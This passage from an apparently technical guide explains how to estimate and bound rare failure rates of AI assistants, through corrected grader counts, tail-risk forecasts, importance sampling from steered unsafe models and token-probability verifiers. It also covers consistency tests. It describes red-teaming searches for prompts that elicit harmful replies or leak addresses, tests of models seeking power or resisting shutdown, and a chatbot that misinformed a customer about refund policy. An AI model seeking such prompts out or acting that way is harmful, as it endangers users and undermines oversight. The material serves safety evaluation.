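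Shen then applied thresholds set on ARC to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the permitted 20% error rate. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded it by only 1.3 percentage points, but Llama3.1-8B exceeded it by 29.6 and Gemma3-4B by 30.6, so about half of the answers those two gave were wrong. Rescaling the confidence figures for each benchmark reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9. It did not help Llama3.1-8B, whose stated confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Three of the five models had no certificate on ARC, so the test shows more about how badly thresholds transfer than about how badly certificates do. The shop would face the same risk if it set a threshold on questions about delivery times and then used it for warranty disputes.

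Shen also found a flaw in the data that no bound could have revealed. In the version of TruthfulQA that the study used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always answers "A" would have made no errors on the 200 questions used to set the threshold, and the formula would have certified an error rate below 1.5%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program was right 24.8% of the time.

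### Errors by the grader

So far the count of failures has been correct, but the shop's grader makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is p, then

flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

When failures are rare, most of the conversations flagged by even an excellent grader are false alarms. Suppose p is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99.5%. The grader correctly flags 0.09% of conversations and wrongly flags 0.50%, for a total of 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. In a test of 3,000 conversations, it would flag about 18, of which 3 would be real failures.

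If the team knows the two error rates, it can solve the formula for p:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out its statistical properties for model graders. With the figures above, it gives (0.0059 − 0.005) / 0.895, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. The correction requires a grader that does better than guessing (*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, 2026). With a weak grader, the denominator is close to zero and the result becomes unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

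For the shop, the correction is very uncertain even though the grader is good. Chance variation in the 3,000 conversations alone gives the corrected failure rate a 95% range from below zero to about 0.4%. The team also has to estimate the grader's specificity. If the grader wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 conversations that people labeled acceptable, the estimated specificity is 99.5%, but the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.16%, the corrected failure rate is 0.48%, or 9,600 forbidden promises a month. If the false-alarm rate is 0.6%, the corrected failure rate is slightly negative, which is impossible. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points, people would have to label about 80,000 conversations, far more than the 3,000 in the test.

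*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected figure and a method for choosing which cases people should label to narrow that interval. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a pass-or-fail test that keeps the risk of wrongly clearing an unreliable model at a chosen level, such as 5%, even though the grader's error rates are estimates. The test needs fewer conversations when the grader is better.

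The correction is easier to use when the quantity is common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, across 65,704 pairs of comments. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly resampled the model's error rates and the papers. They resampled whole papers rather than single pairs because comments on the same paper aren't independent. They assumed that the model does equally well on pairs of human comments, which the 164 pairs didn't include. A check of this size would be too small for a failure rate near 0.1%, because 3 false alarms in 94 cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 1% or 8%.

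The shop can save work by having people read only the 18 flagged conversations and discard the false alarms, but they won't see the failures the grader missed. If the readers confirm no failures, the bound of 0.1% applies only to failures the grader would catch, so the team has to divide it by the grader's sensitivity. The bound becomes 0.11% if the sensitivity is 90%, but 0.5%, or up to 10,000 failures a month, if it is 20%.

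A sensitivity of 20% is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader for agents that handle customers' transactions and found that it caught about a fifth of the patterns of failure. In one batch, it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flagged rate of 0% can't bound the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the data. The one-fifth figure counts patterns rather than single replies, so it only roughly indicates how many failures such a grader misses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of the grader that produced the shop's score of 0 in 1,000.

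### Bounds on the grader itself

The team can certify a grader the same way it certifies an assistant. It collects conversations that people have labelled, counts the grader's mistakes, and applies the Clopper-Pearson formula. But these conversations must not have been used to train or choose the grader, and labels are often scarce.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, compute a bound from the same examples that they used for training. Normally this would be cheating, because a model can memorise its training examples. PAC-Bayes bounds allow for it by adding a penalty for complexity. Lamb and colleagues started with existing safety graders, trained a small add-on for each, and compressed the add-on into as few bits as possible. An add-on of 80 bits can't memorise much. In one standard form, their bound is

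kl(r, R) ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n)) / 0.05)) / n

where r is the error rate on the n training examples, R is the true error rate, L is the length of the add-on's description in bits, and kl(r, R) = r ln(r/R) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − R)) measures how far apart the two rates are. For example, with 95 bits, 792 examples and 17% errors in training, the true error rate is at most about 36%. With 300,000 examples, the ceiling falls to about 18%.

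Lamb and colleagues tested five graders on four benchmarks. The lowest certified bound on the error rate for each pairing of grader and benchmark ranged from 16.9% to 39.5%. The bounds were loosest on the benchmark with 792 examples, where the graders' measured error on separate test data was 14% to 20%. On the benchmark with about 300,000 examples, the bounds were within 2 percentage points of the measured error. Ordinary add-ons, which can take millions of bits, made fewer errors in testing, between 8% and 15%, but their certified bound was always 100%. A team that wants a certificate from this method therefore has to accept a somewhat worse grader.

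These certificates wouldn't help the shop much. A ceiling of 17% on all errors doesn't separate missed failures from false alarms, and either kind at that rate would obscure a failure rate of 0.1%. The method is most useful to a team that trains its own grader with few labels. Even then, setting some examples aside can work as well or better. In Lamb and colleagues' comparison, bounds from held-out examples were tighter once those examples made up about 10% of the data on the two smallest benchmarks and about 1% on a larger one.

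The certificate also depends on the system the grader monitors. Lamb and colleagues require that this system's weights, sampling settings and system prompt, and the distribution of prompts, stay the same between certification and use. The distribution may include attacks, as long as the sampled attacks come from the same mix as those in later traffic. If the shop replaces system prompt 14 with prompt 15, the assistant's replies may change in ways the grader handles worse, so the grader's certificate lapses along with the assistant's. To renew it, the team has to label a new sample of conversations and run the grader on them.

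## Estimating failures too rare to show up in a test

At 2 cents each to run and grade (another invented figure), the 3 million clean conversations that the shop needs for a bound of 1 in a million would cost $60,000 for every new version of the assistant. That is too much to spend on testing for forbidden refunds. It might be worth spending to test for leaked addresses, but even a rate of 1 in a million would mean two leaks a month.

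Counting failures takes many test conversations, partly because each one records only whether the model failed. The model samples its words, so the same request leads to a failure with some probability, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. One reply without a failure does little to distinguish between these probabilities.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single reply can hide. They put 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak text, to five open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled replies per request, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these may be false alarms, since a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in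 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once. (Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this grader did better than that, at least on Olmo's replies.)

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. They predict how high the largest of these probabilities will be when users send far more queries than the testers did. The method has four steps:

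1. Draw a sample of queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share S of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
4. Extend the line. The score that one query in n reaches is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the corresponding probability is p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

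Under this formula, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the largest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the team tries 1,000 prompts for extracting a customer's address. The top 1% of them work with a probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the best one works with a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and if the trend continues, it falls to 4.5 for the best of 10,000 prompts and to about 3.4 for the best of 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then leak the address about once in 2,400 tries, although the team would almost certainly have seen no leak from its own 1,000 prompts.

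A probability of 10⁻⁸ is too small to measure by sampling replies. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing one specific sentence for each behaviour and computing the probability that the model writes it. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. This method takes little compute, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words.

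Jones and colleagues tested two groups of behaviours on Claude models, misuse and misaligned action. For misuse, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to elicit instructions. For misaligned action, the queries were 100,000 system prompts for business assistants, and multiple-choice questions tested whether the assistant would seek power, resist being switched off or move its own weights elsewhere. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest, as their own method does.

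The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability (misuse) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability (misuse) | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the whole set (misuse, from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
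| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. For the average to be 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it tends to err on the cautious side by overestimating.

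They also ran a smaller test that is closer to what a company would want to know. They sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

### What the forecast assumes about the tail

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the top score grows steadily with the logarithm of the number of queries. Their forecast would be too high if the scores instead approached a ceiling, as in another pattern, and too low if they grew faster, as in the third. They motivate their choice with an analogy to the way models improve during training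 and find that the data often fit, which is reasonable support but not proof.

The fit also relies on only ten points, so a different sample of queries can give a noticeably different line. And the line can only extend a pattern already visible in the sample. If 1 customer in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time, a sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no example of it. In that case, the ten highest scores will contain no sign of the trick.

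Finally, Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most about three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, and they kept the distribution of queries the same. They expect the method to work for larger extrapolations but didn't test this. To get from 1,000 test queries to the shop's 24 million conversations a year, the team would have to extrapolate over more than four orders of magnitude and assume that attackers don't adapt to the assistant.

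### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues offer a better way to estimate the elicitation probabilities. They make an unsafe copy of the model, sample replies from it, and correct for the difference between the copy and the original.

To make the copy, they compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference back in while the model writes. This technique, activation steering, makes harmful replies more common. Then they estimate the original model's failure probability for a query from k of the copy's replies:

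estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the grader finds reply x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that reply, and q(x) is the probability that the copy gives it. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

Suppose the assistant leaks an address in 1 out of 100,000 replies to a prompt, and the steered copy leaks one in 1 out of 10. The team samples 1,000 replies from the copy and finds about 100 leaks. If the copy is 10,000 times more likely than the original to write each of these replies, each one counts as 1/10,000 of a leak. The weighted total is 0.01, and dividing it by the 1,000 replies gives an estimated leak rate of 1 in 100,000 for the original. If the team had sampled 1,000 replies from the original instead, it would have had a 99% chance of finding no leaks.

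The copy should differ from the original no more than necessary, because larger differences make the weights p(x)/q(x) vary widely. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or have the copy write only the opening of the reply and the original write the rest. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the queries. On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting, and about 500 were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions, and it saved the most samples where the failures were rarest.

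This estimate is not an upper confidence bound, though. It is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can give a value that is far too low. For example, if the original model mostly leaks addresses inside order tables and the copy mostly leaks them in ordinary sentences, most runs will miss the leaks in tables. Counting failures in 10,000 replies can't verify estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left out the queries for which the count was zero. So nothing directly confirms their smallest estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to Phi-4.

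The study's most useful finding for testers may be how much a request's wording affects the chance of a harmful reply. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For the worst rewrite, it was 0.28, about 2 million times higher.

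An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the next. For unseen queries, Angell and colleagues estimate the share F(τ) of queries whose risk is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. For example, if 1 query in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, 5,000 queries will almost certainly include one. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and their predictions for the other 70% were close. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts versions of nearly every question on both sides and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first.

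### Searching for rare prompts from outside

Activation steering requires the model's weights, which the shop doesn't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. It looks for rare prompts and has the model always choose its most probable next token, so the replies don't vary by chance.

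Eshra and colleagues start with a batch of random prompts and score the severity of each reply. They keep the prompts with the worst replies, generate similar prompts whose replies are at least as bad, and repeat. This lets them calculate a small probability as a product of larger ones. If they keep the worst 10% three times and 30% of the last batch exceeds the severity limit, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. They applied this method to ten open-weight models and to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations per estimate.

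The method needs a failure that can be measured by degree. Eshra and colleagues chose overlong replies and, for the open-weight models, also repetitive ones, because both are easy to score. A forbidden promise would need a similar scale, because with only yes-or-no grades the search can't rank clean replies by how close they came to failing. The prompts in the study come from a program that draws random numbers and converts them into strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary, not from customers. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

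### Computing bounds from token probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. *BEAVER*, the verifier that Chaudhary and colleagues used in their leak tests, computes its bounds directly from these probabilities rather than from sampled replies.

It stores the beginnings of possible replies in a tree, the token trie. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of any beginning is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The ends of the branches form the frontier. Some are complete replies that the grader has accepted or rejected, and the rest are unresolved. The total probability of the rejected replies is a lower bound on the failure probability, and adding everything unresolved gives an upper bound. (The paper states its bounds for acceptable replies, which comes to the same thing.)

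Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that broke after the warranty ran out. To keep the example short, each step adds a whole phrase. *BEAVER* always takes the most probable unresolved item next:

| Item examined | Its probability | What happens | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty reply) | 1.00 | Opens "Sorry" (0.70), "Sure" (0.20), "Let me" (0.10) | 0 to 1 |
| "Sorry" | 0.70 | Opens "Sorry, no refund." (0.63), "Sorry, but" (0.07) | 0 to 1 |
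| "Sorry, no refund." | 0.63 | Grader accepts it | 0 to 0.37 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | Opens "Sure, we'll refund you." (0.15), "Sure, if" (0.05) | 0 to 0.37 |
| "Sure, we'll refund you." | 0.15 | Grader rejects it | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| "Let me" | 0.10 | Opens "Let me ask a colleague." (0.09), "Let me see" (0.01) | 0.15 to 0.37 |
| "Let me ask a colleague." | 0.09 | Grader accepts it | 0.15 to 0.28 |

The team can stop after any row and still have valid bounds, with no 5% risk of error. The remaining gap of 0.13 is the combined probability of the three unfinished beginnings. The calculation takes four forward passes, each a run of the network that produces one set of next-token probabilities. *BEAVER* proves that no method of this type can resolve every sequence above a chosen probability, the tolerance, in fewer passes.

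The tests covered leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, with 300 prompts per task and replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if the failure probability was certainly above 10%, and as safe if it was certainly no higher. These are the results for two of the tasks:

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
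| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

*BEAVER*'s main result is that it certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, with fewer forward passes. That sampling method is unusual because it adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies it has drawn, which is also meant to give a certain answer. Simply counting the toxic replies in a sample would have done much better. On the toxicity prompts, at least 68% of Gemma's output was toxic on average. If seven out of ten sampled replies are toxic, the failure probability is above 39% with 95% confidence. Ten replies take at most 320 passes, whereas *BEAVER* used 595 on average. For failures this common, *BEAVER*'s advantage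 is that its answer is certain, so a tester who can accept a 5% risk of error doesn't need it.

To show that a failure is rare, *BEAVER* needs a low upper bound on its probability, which is hard to get. Even with a tolerance of 0.001, the average gap between the bounds on the toxicity task was 22 to 39 percentage points, because a huge number of improbable replies add up. To show that a prompt fails less than once in a million, *BEAVER* would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability, and the number of possible sequences grows with the length of the reply.

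Models that write out their reasoning before answering are even harder to verify. For these, *BEAVER* samples the reasoning and bounds only the answer that follows it. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, *BEAVER* still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another, so a tester who read only the reasoning would miss these failures.

### Looking for harmful replies in the same tree

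*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* searches the same kind of tree but prioritizes beginnings that are both probable and similar, in the model's internal activations, to known harmful replies. When the grader judges a beginning harmful, the method adds its probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch. The total is a guaranteed lower bound even if the similarity measure is poor, because a poor measure only makes the search miss harmful replies.

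In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, counting found no harmful reply and gave a range of 0 to 5.2% for the rate of harmful replies. The guided search raised the lower bound to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which still left a range of five orders of magnitude. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At exactly that rate, sending the prompt a billion times a day would produce one harmful reply in about 120 years. The true rate may be far higher, and the method cannot rule that out.

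The main difference in what the two methods guarantee is that *BEAVER* can certify a prompt as risky or safe, while the guided search can only show that a failure is possible and has at least a certain probability. The *BEAVER* researchers tested their own version of the guided search and found that it certified fewer risky prompts for the same budget per prompt. But they used a threshold of 10%. A search that starts with the most probable replies may never reach a harmful one with a probability of 10⁻⁷, and the guided search is designed to find such replies. It also returns the replies, which a developer can use in further training.

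### What access each method needs

| Method | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Probabilities of chosen texts, or many replies per query | A forecast for more queries from the same distribution |
| Angell and colleagues | Weights | An estimate for one query |
| Eshra and colleagues | Replies only | An estimate for a constructed set of prompts |
| *BEAVER* | Next-token probabilities | Lower and upper bounds for one prompt |
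| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* | Weights and next-token probabilities | A lower bound for one prompt |

Because the shop rents its model, it can use only the method of Eshra and colleagues, or that of Jones and colleagues with repeated sampling, unless the developer supplies token probabilities. The developer could run the other methods for the shop, but it would need system prompt 14 and a sample of real requests. *BEAVER* covers only the model's unmodified probabilities, so its bounds may not hold under the shop's sampling settings.

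### Why a bound for one prompt doesn't cover the rest

The failure rate across all customers is an average over their prompts:

failure rate = Σ w(x) · p(x)

where w(x) is the share of conversations that open with prompt x, and p(x) is the probability that the assistant fails on it. A bound from *BEAVER* limits one p(x). If 999 prompts in 1,000 fail once in 10 million tries and the last one fails once in five, the overall rate is about 1 in 5,000, and nearly all of it comes from a single prompt. A bound on any of the other 999 would be correct and badly misleading.

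To cover a population of prompts, testers also have to sample the prompts. *BEAVER* draws 300 at random from a large set of requests combined with adversarial system prompts, then applies the Clopper-Pearson formula to the number it certifies as risky. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the address-leak set were risky for each of the five models. That is a strong result from a small sample, but it describes a set of prompts designed to provoke failures.

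Showing that failures are rare is much harder. Suppose a team used a perfect tool to prove that the assistant never fails on any of 3,000 randomly drawn prompts. The assistant could still fail every time on up to 0.1% of the remaining prompts, so the upper confidence bound would be no lower than if the team had run each prompt once and seen no failures. To claim a lower rate from the same 3,000 prompts, the team has to assume something about the prompts it didn't draw, as Jones and colleagues do when they extend a line through ten points.

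## Measuring consistency and reading the result

All the estimates so far depend on a grader that can tell a forbidden promise from an acceptable reply. Sometimes a team has no such grader, because nobody knows the right answer or because an expert would need an hour to find it. The team can still compare the system's answers with each other. If the assistant tells one customer that an opened kettle qualifies for a refund and tells another that it doesn't, the team can see that something is wrong without checking the returns policy.

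People use the word "consistency" for at least three measurements:

- **Repeating an input.** The team sends the identical request several times. Differences come from chance, either in the way the model picks its words or in the hardware and software around it.
- **Comparing equivalent inputs.** The team asks "Can I return an opened kettle?" and "I've opened the kettle, can I still send it back?", which should get the same answer.
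- **Checking related answers.** The questions differ and so may the answers, but some combinations are impossible. If day 20 is too late for a refund, so is day 25.

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the research and found no agreed definition of consistency, and some published definitions contradict each other. A supplier's claim that its model is "95% consistent" therefore means little until the supplier describes the test.

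Teams can also confuse these measurements. Suppose rewording a question changes the assistant's answer in 12% of pairs, but asking the same question twice changes it in 10%. The rewording then has little effect, and a team that spends a month on paraphrases will leave most of the inconsistency in place. So a test of equivalent inputs needs a repeat test as its baseline. It should also use the sampling settings that customers will get, since Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely words more likely) can make a model look more inconsistent than it normally is.

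### Testing without an answer key

Software engineers have long checked programs whose correct output they don't know by testing whether a relation holds across several runs, which they call metamorphic testing. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, adapted this idea to models that may be better at a task than any person who could grade them. They define a check by two conditions, P and Q:

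if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds for the inputs, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) must hold for the right answers.

In the kettle example, P is "these two questions mean the same" and Q is "the two answers are equal". The tester must be able to check P and Q but doesn't need to know the right answers. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues' main test case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). On a board without pawns or castling, turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating shouldn't change. They tested this on 200,000 randomly generated positions. The ratings of the same position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. When two ratings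 of one position are 0.5 apart, at least one of them must be off by 0.25 or more.

The number of violations found depends heavily on which positions the tester checks. Swapping the two players' pieces changed the rating by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of 400,000 positions from a database of games. This was a different check as well as a different set of positions, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many pawnless positions with inconsistent ratings when they used a search algorithm as when they drew positions at random.

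Researchers also checked language models on questions that have no answer key. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo forecast sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, which a record can't do. When asked to decide on bail, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant it to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

Several benchmarks have followed. Novikova and colleagues find that most cover only one type of consistency or a few kinds of task, and that most studies rely on automatic metrics without human judgement. They also find surprisingly few methods that make a model more consistent. Other researchers have returned to simply repeating the same task, this time with agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools. These researchers have an answer key, and they test whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again.

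### What disagreement proves about error

Disagreement puts a floor under the error rate. Suppose a team asks N pairs of equivalent yes/no questions and the assistant gives different answers in a share d of them. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, so the team has found dN errors among 2N answers. In the other pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong. If w is the share of pairs in which both are wrong, then

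error rate = d/2 + w

The team can measure d but not w. Since w can't be negative, the error rate is at least d/2, so 12% disagreement means at least 6% error. Since w can't exceed 1 − d, the error rate is at most 1 − d/2, which is 94% in this example. If d is zero, the error rate can be anything from 0% to 100%.

The floor also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, as long as only one is right. It gets weaker for related questions, where the error rate is at least v/n if each check compares n answers and a share v of the checks fail. Repeated yes/no answers can make it stronger. If the assistant approves a refund in three runs out of five and denies it in two, at least two of the five answers are wrong.

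Chance can distort the calculation, and so can pairs that aren't truly equivalent. If 60 of 500 randomly drawn pairs produce disagreements, the 95% lower bound on the disagreement rate across all such pairs is just under 10%, so the lower bound on the error rate is just under 5%. Some disagreements may also be correct, because phrases such as "after a month" and "after 30 days" can fall on different sides of a deadline. If 2% of the pairs differ in this way, up to 2 percentage points of the disagreement rate may be correct behaviour.

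Third, the floor applies to the error rate averaged over both wordings. If the team pairs real customer questions with program-written paraphrases, the assistant might make all of its errors on the paraphrases. With 12% disagreement, its error rate would then be 12% on the paraphrases and zero on the customers' questions. The team can draw conclusions about customers only if both wordings in each pair are ones that customers would use.

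Perfect consistency does not show that a model can do its task. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, trained several small language models to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They then checked whether the judgement changed when they swapped the order of the sentences or changed the punctuation in the labels in front of them. One model, Electra-small, was 100% consistent under both changes because it had learned to answer "equivalent" every time. It was right in 68.4% of cases, the share of pairs that were equivalent.

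The same experiment also shows the opposite problem. T5-base was right on 85.8% of the pairs in their original form, but when Jang and colleagues replaced the colons in the labels with square brackets, it changed its answer on every pair. By the d/2 rule, at least half of its answers across the two formats were wrong, which its accuracy on one format would not have shown.

A customer-service bot can be consistently wrong, like Electra-small. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy excluded this, and a tribunal made the airline pay damages. A chatbot that gave every customer this answer, however they worded the question, would pass any consistency test while leaving the airline owing money to all of them.

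### Two agents with the same score

For agents, the usual figure is the share of tasks that the agent completes in a single run. Two very different agents can have the same figure. Imagine that one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance on every task, every time:

| | Always solves the same 60% | Solves every task 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
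| Success in one run | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five runs | 60% | 8% |

The 8% is 0.6⁵, and the 99% is 1 − 0.4⁵. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k runs pass@k and the chance of success in all k runs pass^k. Both figures are correct, so someone who wants to advertise the erratic agent can quote pass@5, while a critic can quote pass^5.

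To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, averaged over the tasks:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For a task with four successes in five runs, pass^1 is 0.8 and pass^2 is 0.6. Pass^5 is zero because one run failed.

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the agent with the fixed 60%, which they consider far more manageable. They measure the difference with a score they call outcome consistency:

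C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, and 0 if it solves it exactly half the time. With five runs, a task with one or four successes contributes 0.36, and one with two or three contributes 0.04. (An earlier preprint stated the calculation wrongly, so anyone who wants to use the formula should take it from the 2026 version.)

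The agent with the fixed 60% scores 1 and the erratic one should score 0.04. With five runs per task, however, the erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average, because its results, like five tosses of a slightly biased coin, often come out lopsided. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs per task.

An agent that fails every task also scores 1. This metric is therefore not quite independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that solves 95% of its runs can't score below 0.81, while one that solves 50% can score close to zero. An agent that improves from very low to middling accuracy may well become less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because the models failed those tasks every time.

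### How reliability moved as accuracy rose

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues derived from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. They group the metrics under four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs stay the same | Five runs of every task |
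| Robustness | Whether success survives faults, new data formats and new wordings | Tool errors with a probability of 20%, renamed fields, five paraphrases per task |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Another model reads the record of the run |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve web searches and files. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, and is close to what the shop wants to do. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

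Accuracy rose steadily over the two years. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose much more slowly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The average excludes safety so that a good score elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Outcome consistency was low in every case, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. But newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their success rate.

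The average rose slowly partly because two of the three robustness metrics had little room to improve. Most models already recovered from tool errors and handled changed formats nearly every time. The study is also limited by its use of a single agent program for each benchmark. It set the temperature to zero wherever the models allowed it, so the results may overstate how reliable the same agents would be at a higher temperature.

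The metric for wording divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, so it can miss changes in which tasks an agent solves. If an agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks in the original wording and 60 in the new one, it gets a perfect 1, even if it now fails 20 of the tasks it solved before and solves 20 others instead. To find out whether wording matters, a team has to compare the results task by task.

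Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but they say no current agent is near that on realistic tasks. Harder tasks also keep arriving as models improve, so we can't assume that better models will be enough to make agents reliable.

### Why an agent fails the second time

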